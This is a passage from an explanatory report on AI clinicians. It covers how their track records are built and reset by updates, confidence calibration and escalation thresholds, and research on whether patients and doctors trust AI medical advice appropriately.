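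A good record with one population may not hold for another. Only 1.5% of the patients in the Kenyan trial were over 55, so its results are weak evidence about how the AI would do with an 80-year-old who takes ten drugs. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the Swedish trial used one company's AI and one company's mammography equipment, and had no data on the women's race or ethnicity.

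The people who judge the results may have a stake in them. Two physicians decided whether AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis, and one of them had been a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. The ratings may be fair, but readers have to trust that they are. Choosing independent judges, as Agweyu and colleagues did, removes this doubt with little extra effort.

Even independent reviewers miss errors, especially if they see the AI's decision before making their own. The doctor in the earlier example of 100 cases caught only 3 of the AI's 10 errors. If reviewers caught 3 in 10 harmful decisions, 30,000 cases with no reported harm would rule out only harm rates above 1 in 3,000. Missed errors also raise concordance, the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI, which matters for Utah's prescribing pilot, covered below.

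### When an update resets the count

After 50 conversations, the Boston researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right. Strictly, though, they had two records of 50 conversations without a stop instead of one record of 100, and each is compatible with a stop rate as high as about 6%.

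AI products often change before a trial's results are published. The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in 2022, and its final results came out in 2026. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed measure of what AI can do. LaRocco and colleagues similarly criticize regulators for requiring documents about a model's average performance at release but no record of how it behaves afterwards.

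If every update erased an AI's track record, a product that improved regularly could never build one up, and a company might leave a known fault unfixed to keep its record. If updates never affected the record, a company could earn trust with one model and then use that trust to sell a different one. A better rule would depend on how many of the AI's decisions the update changes.

This is easy to measure for a system that reads a fixed image. The company can run the new version on 30,000 stored images whose outcomes are known. If its decisions differ from the old version's on 300 images, independent doctors can examine those, and the other 29,700 outcomes still count. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the company would have to repeat the test several times.

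Stored cases work less well for a chatbot, because a new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how last year's patients would have answered them. A chatbot's count should therefore restart when its developer replaces the underlying model, but not when the developer corrects a telephone number. For changes in between, such as a new safety filter, replaying old conversations could show whether the advice has changed enough to require testing with new patients. The product could stay on the market after a restart. Under the staged approach of Zabolotnii and colleagues, it could go back to making recommendations for a doctor to approve until the new version has built its own record.

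### How quickly AI can collect cases

An AI clinician can reach these numbers far faster than a doctor can. Penda's clinics recorded 87,931 visits in 11 weeks, so a tool used in all the clinics could reach 30,000 patients in about a month. A doctor who saw 100 patients a week would need nearly six years, and that record would be evidence about only that doctor. All patients who use the same version of a model add to a single record.

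AI also leaves better evidence than most hospitals have about their doctors' decisions. Penda logged what the model saw, what it advised and what the officer finally wrote, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. After a month, Penda found from the logs that officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as officers who couldn't. It then coached the officers, and the share of uncorrected problems fell.

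Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for the control group, recording the model's advice without showing it to anyone, so it could count the warnings that officers couldn't see. A company could test a new version this way on tens of thousands of real patients before anyone acted on its advice, which has no equivalent for trainee surgeons.

It may also seem unfair to demand 30,000 cases from software when patients accept a newly licensed doctor who has treated far fewer. In places with few doctors, waiting for a perfect record also harms patients. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, so the realistic alternative to an AI clinician there may be a hurried consultation or none.

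However, a new doctor has years of supervised practice and can harm only their own patients, whereas a model that sees 30,000 people in a month could harm all of them in that time. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. A dangerous dose may show its effects within days, but the Swedish researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed, and enrolling a million more women would not have shortened the wait. An AI clinician could therefore earn trust quickly for renewing a familiar drug but much more slowly for telling people that a lump is harmless.

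### A record the public could use

The Kenyan trial comes closest to a usable public record. Agweyu and colleagues published the tool's full instructions and a list of every adverse event, and have promised to release the model's inputs and outputs with patients' identities removed. But the trial covered only three months, and a product in daily use would need a regularly updated record.

An entry for an imaginary prescribing system might read as follows. Between March and August, version 4.1 received 41,000 requests for repeat prescriptions from adults at 60 named clinics. It referred 6,000 to a doctor and decided the other 35,000 itself. Ninety days later, hospital and death records showed the outcomes for 34,300 of the patients whose requests it had decided. Doctors with no ties to the company found four serious harms and attributed two to the system's decisions.

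The entry would give the patients' ages and illnesses so that readers could see whether people like them were included. It would also give the same figures for doctors who handled similar requests, state who paid for the reviews, and list every change to the software. It would report the upper limit as well as the observed rate of harm. Two harms in 34,300 cases is about 1 in 17,000, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 5,400.

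The entry should also include what is known about the 700 patients who could not be traced. If the system's decisions harmed ten of them, its true rate of harm over those six months would be about six times the published rate.

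## Can an AI clinician tell us when not to trust it?

A track record shows how often an AI clinician is right on average, but a patient needs to know whether it is right this time. A good family doctor who sees an unfamiliar rash refers the patient to a specialist. An AI clinician can do the same only if something in its output distinguishes the cases it is likely to get wrong. The usual candidate is a confidence score attached to each answer.

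### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 850 of them are right. If its confidence were perfectly calibrated, 950 would be right. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but a doctor who relies on the 95% figure expects 50 errors and gets 150.

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one figure. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, calculate it by sorting a model's answers into bins by confidence. They find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

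ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

If the same system also gave 1,000 answers at 70% confidence and 680 were right, its calibration error would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

A low calibration error does not make confidence useful. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), five models had calibration errors between 0.133 and 0.317. A baseline that ignored the patient and always gave each action its usual frequency as its probability had an error of 0.009. Its confidence was accurate, but it gave every patient the same numbers, so it could not help anyone decide whom to refer. To be useful, confidence must also be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

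### Setting a threshold

An AI escalates a case when it hands the case to a human clinician instead of deciding it. The simplest rule is to escalate whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. A perfectly calibrated system that decides 500 cases at 98% confidence, 300 at 90% and 200 at 70% would make 10, 30 and 60 errors in the three groups.

| Threshold | Cases escalated | Cases the AI decides | Errors among those | Right answers escalated |
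|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| 80% | 200 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 140 |
| 95% | 500 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 410 |

The first 200 referrals remove 60 errors, or about one for every three referrals. Raising the threshold to 95% removes another 30 errors but requires 300 more referrals, or ten for each error removed. These figures assume that the doctor gets the referred cases right, but cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the doctor too.

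The threshold works less well if the system is overconfident. If it reported 97% confidence for the 300 cases in which it is right 90% of the time, they would all pass a 95% threshold, and errors would rise from 10 to 40. A hospital that discovered this in testing could raise the threshold, as long as the system still reported higher confidence for answers that were more likely to be right.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, found this with two real models. TypeSafe AI's Jev, which chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each, was better calibrated than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 examination questions, with a calibration error of 0.063 compared with 0.146. With a 90% confidence threshold for answering, Jev answered 52.9% of the questions and got 93.4% of those right, while GPT-6 Sol answered 93.2% and got 85.9% of those right. But when GPT-6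 Sol's threshold was raised so that it answered only 52.8% of the questions, it got 94.2% of those right.

A confidence threshold that works for one task may fail for another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev's answers at 90% confidence or more were 98.5% correct on examination questions and 84.6% correct on difficult written cases. The second figure comes from 13 answers, two of them wrong. But across all 52 difficult cases, Jev's confidence averaged 66% and its accuracy was 50%, whereas the two matched on the examination questions.

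### When the average hides a group

A system can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some patients. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and exactly 900 are right. It is right for 874 of the 950 patients with healthy kidneys (92%), but for only 26 of the 50 with kidney failure (52%). A doctor treating a patient with kidney failure would see 90% confidence, even though the system is wrong for almost half of these patients. A rule that escalates cases when confidence falls below 85% would not escalate any of them.

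In tests, too, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy varies by specialty. Boie and colleagues asked six models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties, and the average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that difference may come from harder questions, because they did not control for difficulty. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that the reliability of models' uncertainty depends on specialty and type of question. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was slightly underconfident overall. But when a case mixed moderate Alzheimer-type symptoms with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to measure the problem, but doctors would recognise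 the confusion.

A hospital can address this by checking calibration separately for each group, but that takes a lot of cases. With 26 right answers out of 50, the system's true accuracy for patients with kidney failure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 65%. Until the hospital has enough cases from a group, it could send everyone in that group to a doctor, whatever confidence the system reports.

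### Two reasons for being unsure

An AI clinician may be unsure because the case is ambiguous, as when two drugs both suit a patient and there is no good evidence that either is better. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. The AI may also be unsure because its training data included few patients similar to the one being treated, who might be a pregnant woman with a transplanted kidney. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The system might report 50% confidence in either situation.

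LaRocco and colleagues argue that when a case is ambiguous, the AI should list the competing options so that the doctor and patient can choose between them, perhaps by their side effects. But they argue that when the AI lacks relevant data, it should show no recommendation, because the doctor might accept a baseless suggestion.

A simpler reason for doubt is often that nobody has asked the patient an important question. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 invented cases, each at four stages of completeness. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. Yang and Wu had no answer key for the best action, so they cannot say which model chose well, but a patient's chance of reaching a doctor clearly depended on the model.

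More options did not make decisions safer overall. Yang and Wu also gave one of the models, Qwen, a choice between only diagnosing and abstaining. Compared with this two-way choice, the three-way choice avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 right ones, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a chatbot is to ask for one. In Boie and colleagues' tests, the calibration error of the confidence figures the models stated was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six models in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

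Newer models can still be badly overconfident. On Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's examination questions, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy 82.7%. Flagging every answer below 90% confidence would have caught only 57 of its 237 errors. However, the test included 277 trick questions with no correct medical answer among the options, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. The gap was smaller on difficult published cases, where the model's confidence was 90.8% and its accuracy 82.4%.

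*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) argues that training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer raises their accuracy but inflates their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both models and people are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Neither Boie's team nor Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked doctors to rate their confidence on the same questions, so their results cannot show whether doctors would judge their own accuracy better.

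A model also computes a probability for each word it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. But OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), so a hospital using one of those models could not rely on them.

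### When the right answer is missing

Removing the correct option from a question, as Bedi and colleagues did with MedQA, can also show whether a model withholds an answer when it should. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-5 ordinary questions, and its confidence (80.9%) was close to its accuracy (82.8%). They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which GPT-5 chose only 19% of the time.

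That option described the problem poorly, because the question still contained all its information and only the correct answer was missing. The wording of the option matters a great deal. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on complex published cases. GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong answers about 50% of the time when it could choose "None of the above", 25% when the option was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". An AI clinician that avoids asking for help is worrying, but even with "None of the above", GPT-5.2 picked a wrong answer in about half of the cases.

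Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that information might be missing, and GPT-5's confidence barely changed. They treat this as a failure, but the warnings removed no information from the questions and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall, so lower confidence was not warranted.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reluctance to abstain, but models do hold back in some settings. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested models in a simulated medical records system, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 93.3% of the tasks where the right choice was to do nothing and 77.3% of those that required action. It may be easier for a model to recognize that a patient needs no treatment than to recognize that its own diagnosis is unreliable.

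### Asking again

Another method is to ask the same question many times and treat disagreement as a warning. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times and grouped answers with the same meaning (*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, 2026). They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log₁₀ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if they all differ.

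GPT-4o got 51.7% of all the questions right. When the researchers discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3, it got 76.3% of the rest right, but only 334 were left. Even this strict limit allows a lot of disagreement among the model's answers. If nine answers name one disease and six name another, the entropy is 0.29, below the limit.

Repeated sampling cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. In one example, all 15 answers wrongly said that an image was an MRI scan without contrast dye. GPT-4o is an old model, and the method may work less well on newer ones. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were repeated errors of this kind.

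### Listing the possibilities

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a list long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A hospital collects past cases with known diagnoses and checks what probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose it was at least 15% in nine cases out of ten. For each new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If new patients resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will include the right diagnosis, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The system can act when the list has one entry and escalate when it has several.

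The 90% is an average across all the lists, however. Of 1,000 patients, 600 might get a list with only one diagnosis, which is right for 520 of them, while the longer lists include the right diagnosis for 380 of the other 400. That makes 900 in total, but an AI that acts on the single diagnoses is wrong for 80 of 600 patients, or 13%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore tries to control the error rate among the answers a system actually gives. Conversation is harder still because correct advice can take many forms, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out.

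Machcha and colleagues tested the method on medical examination questions and found that accuracy was lower when the lists were longer. But when they deleted key details from the questions, the lists grew only slightly. An AI clinician with the same weakness would fail to escalate many patients who had left out something important.

### What 136 prescribers wanted

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off if the patient's condition was not complex, and 14% if it was. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, at most 5% supported it and more than 83% opposed it.

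The survey then described an AI that stops and passes the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. Without this feature, 67.4% of respondents said they would not permit AI to prescribe. The survey had no option for never permitting it, so the figure probably includes many who would object either way. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the threshold. Another 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or mixed bodies, but no single option had a majority.

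Respondents also compared two AIs that escalate some cases, one calibrated and one uncalibrated, with an AI that never escalates. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally safe, the calibrated AI averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. The second rating is odd because it means respondents considered an AI that escalates some cases less safe than one that escalates none. The clinicians may have feared false reassurance, but they also saw the two AIs labelled "calibrated" and "uncalibrated", which may have suggested the answer.

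About 60% said that an ambiguous case and an unfamiliar patient required fundamentally different approaches. Their preferred displays differed too:

| What the screen should show | Several drugs are defensible | Patient is rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

This broadly supports LaRocco and colleagues' view, although more than a third still wanted to see options that the AI had little basis for ranking. The next section covers how such displays affect doctors' decisions.

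Finally, respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible five parties would be if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. The AI company, regulator and health system received a higher average rating than the clinician and patient. This comparison understates how responsible respondents held the clinician, because patients received the lowest ratings and pulled down the average for the pair.

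When the AI did not escalate, respondents blamed the company more if the AI was highly confident than if it was unsure. When the AI escalated and the clinician agreed with it, respondents blamed the clinician slightly more if the AI had reported low confidence. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians will accept more responsibility when they can see the AI's uncertainty and make the decision themselves.

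Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the results more negative. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 67.4% figure. Opposition to new prescriptions was so widespread that a better sample would probably not reverse the result. But the survey measures what clinicians would accept, not whether escalation makes prescribing safe.

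### How much autonomy is left?

LaRocco and colleagues want AI prescribing to meet three conditions: calibrated escalation, a display that distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty, and a record of the reasoning behind each decision. They argue that a system meeting all three would resemble closely supervised decision support, so it would lack most of what "autonomy" usually means.

Whether they do depends on how many cases the system escalates. In the example above, at a threshold of 80%, the AI decides 800 of 1,000 cases without a doctor's approval, and those decisions are autonomous. A family doctor who refers one patient in ten to a specialist still practises independently with the other nine. Keeping a record of the reasoning doesn't make a decision supervised either, since a reviewer may read it only after the patient has taken the drug. The argument is stronger for new drugs and complex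 patients, where a cautious threshold might send nearly everyone to a doctor.

LaRocco and colleagues also consider the objection that a narrow scope and conservative design might keep patients safe without reliable confidence figures, but reply that an AI with the power to prescribe still needs some signal for each decision. Current models are confidently wrong so often, though, that fixed rules look like the safer first check. A rule that sends every patient with kidney failure to a doctor would have caught all 24 errors in that group, while the 85% threshold caught none.

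## Do patients and doctors trust AI to the right degree?

An AI clinician that hands over the right cases can still do harm if patients follow its bad advice or doctors ignore its good advice. Many studies of trust in AI measure only how much people trust it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. We can't tell whether that is too many without knowing which AI the patients had in mind and how accurate it is. Studies that vary the quality of the advice are more useful because they can show whether people trust good advice more than bad advice.

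### What patients say they would choose

For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash, and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis.

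The researchers randomly varied six features: how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved it. From 36,000 imaginary visits, they estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

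| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
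| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

An effect of 18.4 points means that people chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41%. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. An AI better than a specialist scored 0.68 points higher on the five-point scale than one worse than a general practitioner (Wighton 2026, *Medical AI*).

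Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most to patients, but this depends on which performance levels are compared. Few clinics would offer an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did.

Calibration requires trust to rise with performance, but these people knew how good the AI was because the researchers told them. Real patients seldom find out and have to rely on other signs, which can mislead them. Local certification had the smallest effect of the three approvals, although a local review is the best way to find out whether an AI works in a particular hospital. People also rated an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients no lower than one they knew nothing about.

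Another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found that regulatory approval raised the odds that people would intend to use an AI device by 73%, high performance by 59% and oversight by a health professional by 47%. Hearing about that oversight also lowered the odds of wanting a second opinion by 25%. If the overseer misses most of the AI's errors, patients who skip a second opinion because of the oversight lose a useful check.

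### The advice and the label

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people can tell good AI advice from bad. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. Then 96 members of the public rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

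Participants considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They rated the trustworthiness of these answers 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5 on average, respectively. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the accurate advice. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may not have been wrong, since the physicians had marked many of them only "maybe". But the public's trust hardly changed with a difference in quality that mattered to physicians. The chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' study had similar trouble identifying the models' correct suggestions.

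In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had produced it, even if they thought a physician had helped.

The same three researchers found that the label also counts against doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 US adults saw advertisements for a family doctor that either did not mention AI or said that the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or paperwork. Trustworthiness averaged 3.88 out of 5 without AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 with it. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15 when the doctor used AI for treatment, and to 3.32 when the doctor used it only for paperwork. These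 drops are modest, but they affect only doctors who disclose that they use AI.

The lower trust measured in the label experiments was not better matched to the AI's accuracy, since the word "AI" gives patients no information about accuracy. Detailed warnings have a similar limitation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of language models and the rest only the usual short disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, and health-specific cards lowered it further, but they did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

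The warnings may still have helped the people who needed them most. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with the least understanding of language models trusted them most, and the cards reduced trust more among people who knew little about AI. That probably brought their trust closer to how reliable the models are. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones.

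### When doctors get wrong advice

Doctors should be better able than patients to judge AI advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

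Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many would have misdiagnosed them anyway. Still, a survey of these radiologists' opinions would have overstated their caution about AI advice.

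*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a starker experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
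| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists followed bad advice about half the time. Users would probably stop trusting a real product within weeks if it were wrong in 30% of cases, so the experiment is a better guide to how doctors treat a system they have just learned to trust than to everyday error rates.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who, according to NEJM Clinician, had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor received six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had planted serious errors in its advice. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group with the planted errors did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison,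 so it cannot show whether the course helped, but the course clearly did not stop bad advice from misleading doctors.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could separate the two because its AI assistant ran in every consultation but was visible in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 difficult consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' main diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. More than two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance could therefore be doctors and AI being misled by the same symptoms, and the remaining 17 percentage points could be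 due to chance.

The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

### More trust or better-matched trust

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how well doctors' trust matched the accuracy of the advice, using the method from Schemmer and colleagues described earlier. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

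Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. So they did not simply defer to CORA, but they made the wrong choice in about a third of each kind of disagreement.

Physicians who thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. This comparison was not randomised, and wrong answers that seem well supported may come from harder questions. Still, a citation can evidently make a wrong answer persuasive to a specialist who has already found the right one.

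Agentic AI can search guidelines or use medical calculators and show the user each step. Research on these systems more often measures how much doctors like them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge how OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools and GPT-4o answered 315 cases. The physicians trusted the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

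That is evidence of more trust, but it is less clear whether the trust also better matched the accuracy of the answers. The physicians ranked the agentic answer first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong, which suggests that they could often tell the difference. But they had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, so they may have chosen some of those 49 only because the other two were worse. The version without tools did much worse on this measure, partly because physicians sometimes preferred the agentic answer when both were right. No patient's treatment depended on the rankings.

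### Can a supervising doctor supply the missing trust?

The usual answer to doubts about AI is to have a doctor check it. Most experiments so far compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, and the AI often helps. To find out whether a doctor's supervision makes an AI safer, researchers have to compare the supervised AI with the same AI working alone.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians scored 82.6% with CORA's help. CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. If CORA was about as accurate on the other questions, the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers than they did by using their judgement.

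Other trials show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which doctors did better with AI than without it but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

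These trials are weaker evidence against supervision than they appear. They used written cases or images, so somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to record. In a clinic, a supervisor may notice things the AI cannot correct for, such as that the patient looks grey or has misunderstood a question. The case against supervision is strongest where the doctor has only the same information as the AI, as when approving repeat prescriptions from the same records.

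Supervisors do catch errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. They replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2%. That rate is so low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and it misled pathologists in 10% of those. This is still far better than the radiologists did in Dratsch's study.

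Experiments may also exaggerate how readily doctors defer to AI at work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers used a classification program to check whether specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. The program could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who hadn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, although the method would probably miss a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

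Supervision can also make things worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 cases, they changed their judgement of whether the proportion was above 25% to agree with the AI, and in 38 of those their original judgement had been right. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it seemed to make the estimates less accurate.

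### Tired and out of practice

A better AI is harder to supervise because its errors are rarer. Suppose a system is wrong in 1 case in 200 and a doctor spends two minutes checking each case. On average, an error will come up once in nearly seven hours of checking. If the doctor catches 3 errors in 10, like the doctor in the earlier example of 100 cases, they will spend about 22 hours checking for each error they catch. Few people stay alert through that much checking, and a busy clinic would press them to go faster. Nicholson Price, one of Bracic's co-authors, warns in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that hospitals should not assume clinicians will have the time or skill to check AI for each patient. Clinicians may still be blamed for the AI's errors, as the next section discusses.

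Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the workload may also have changed, since the AI was not assigned at random. But if the AI caused even half of the drop, a few months were enough to weaken a well-practised skill, and doctors who train with AI from the start may never fully acquire it.

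### What improves the match

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have done little. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw pictures showing what had influenced the AI, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree with the AI more often, even though the explanations contained errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations, which serve as a kind of explanation, were associated with more acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

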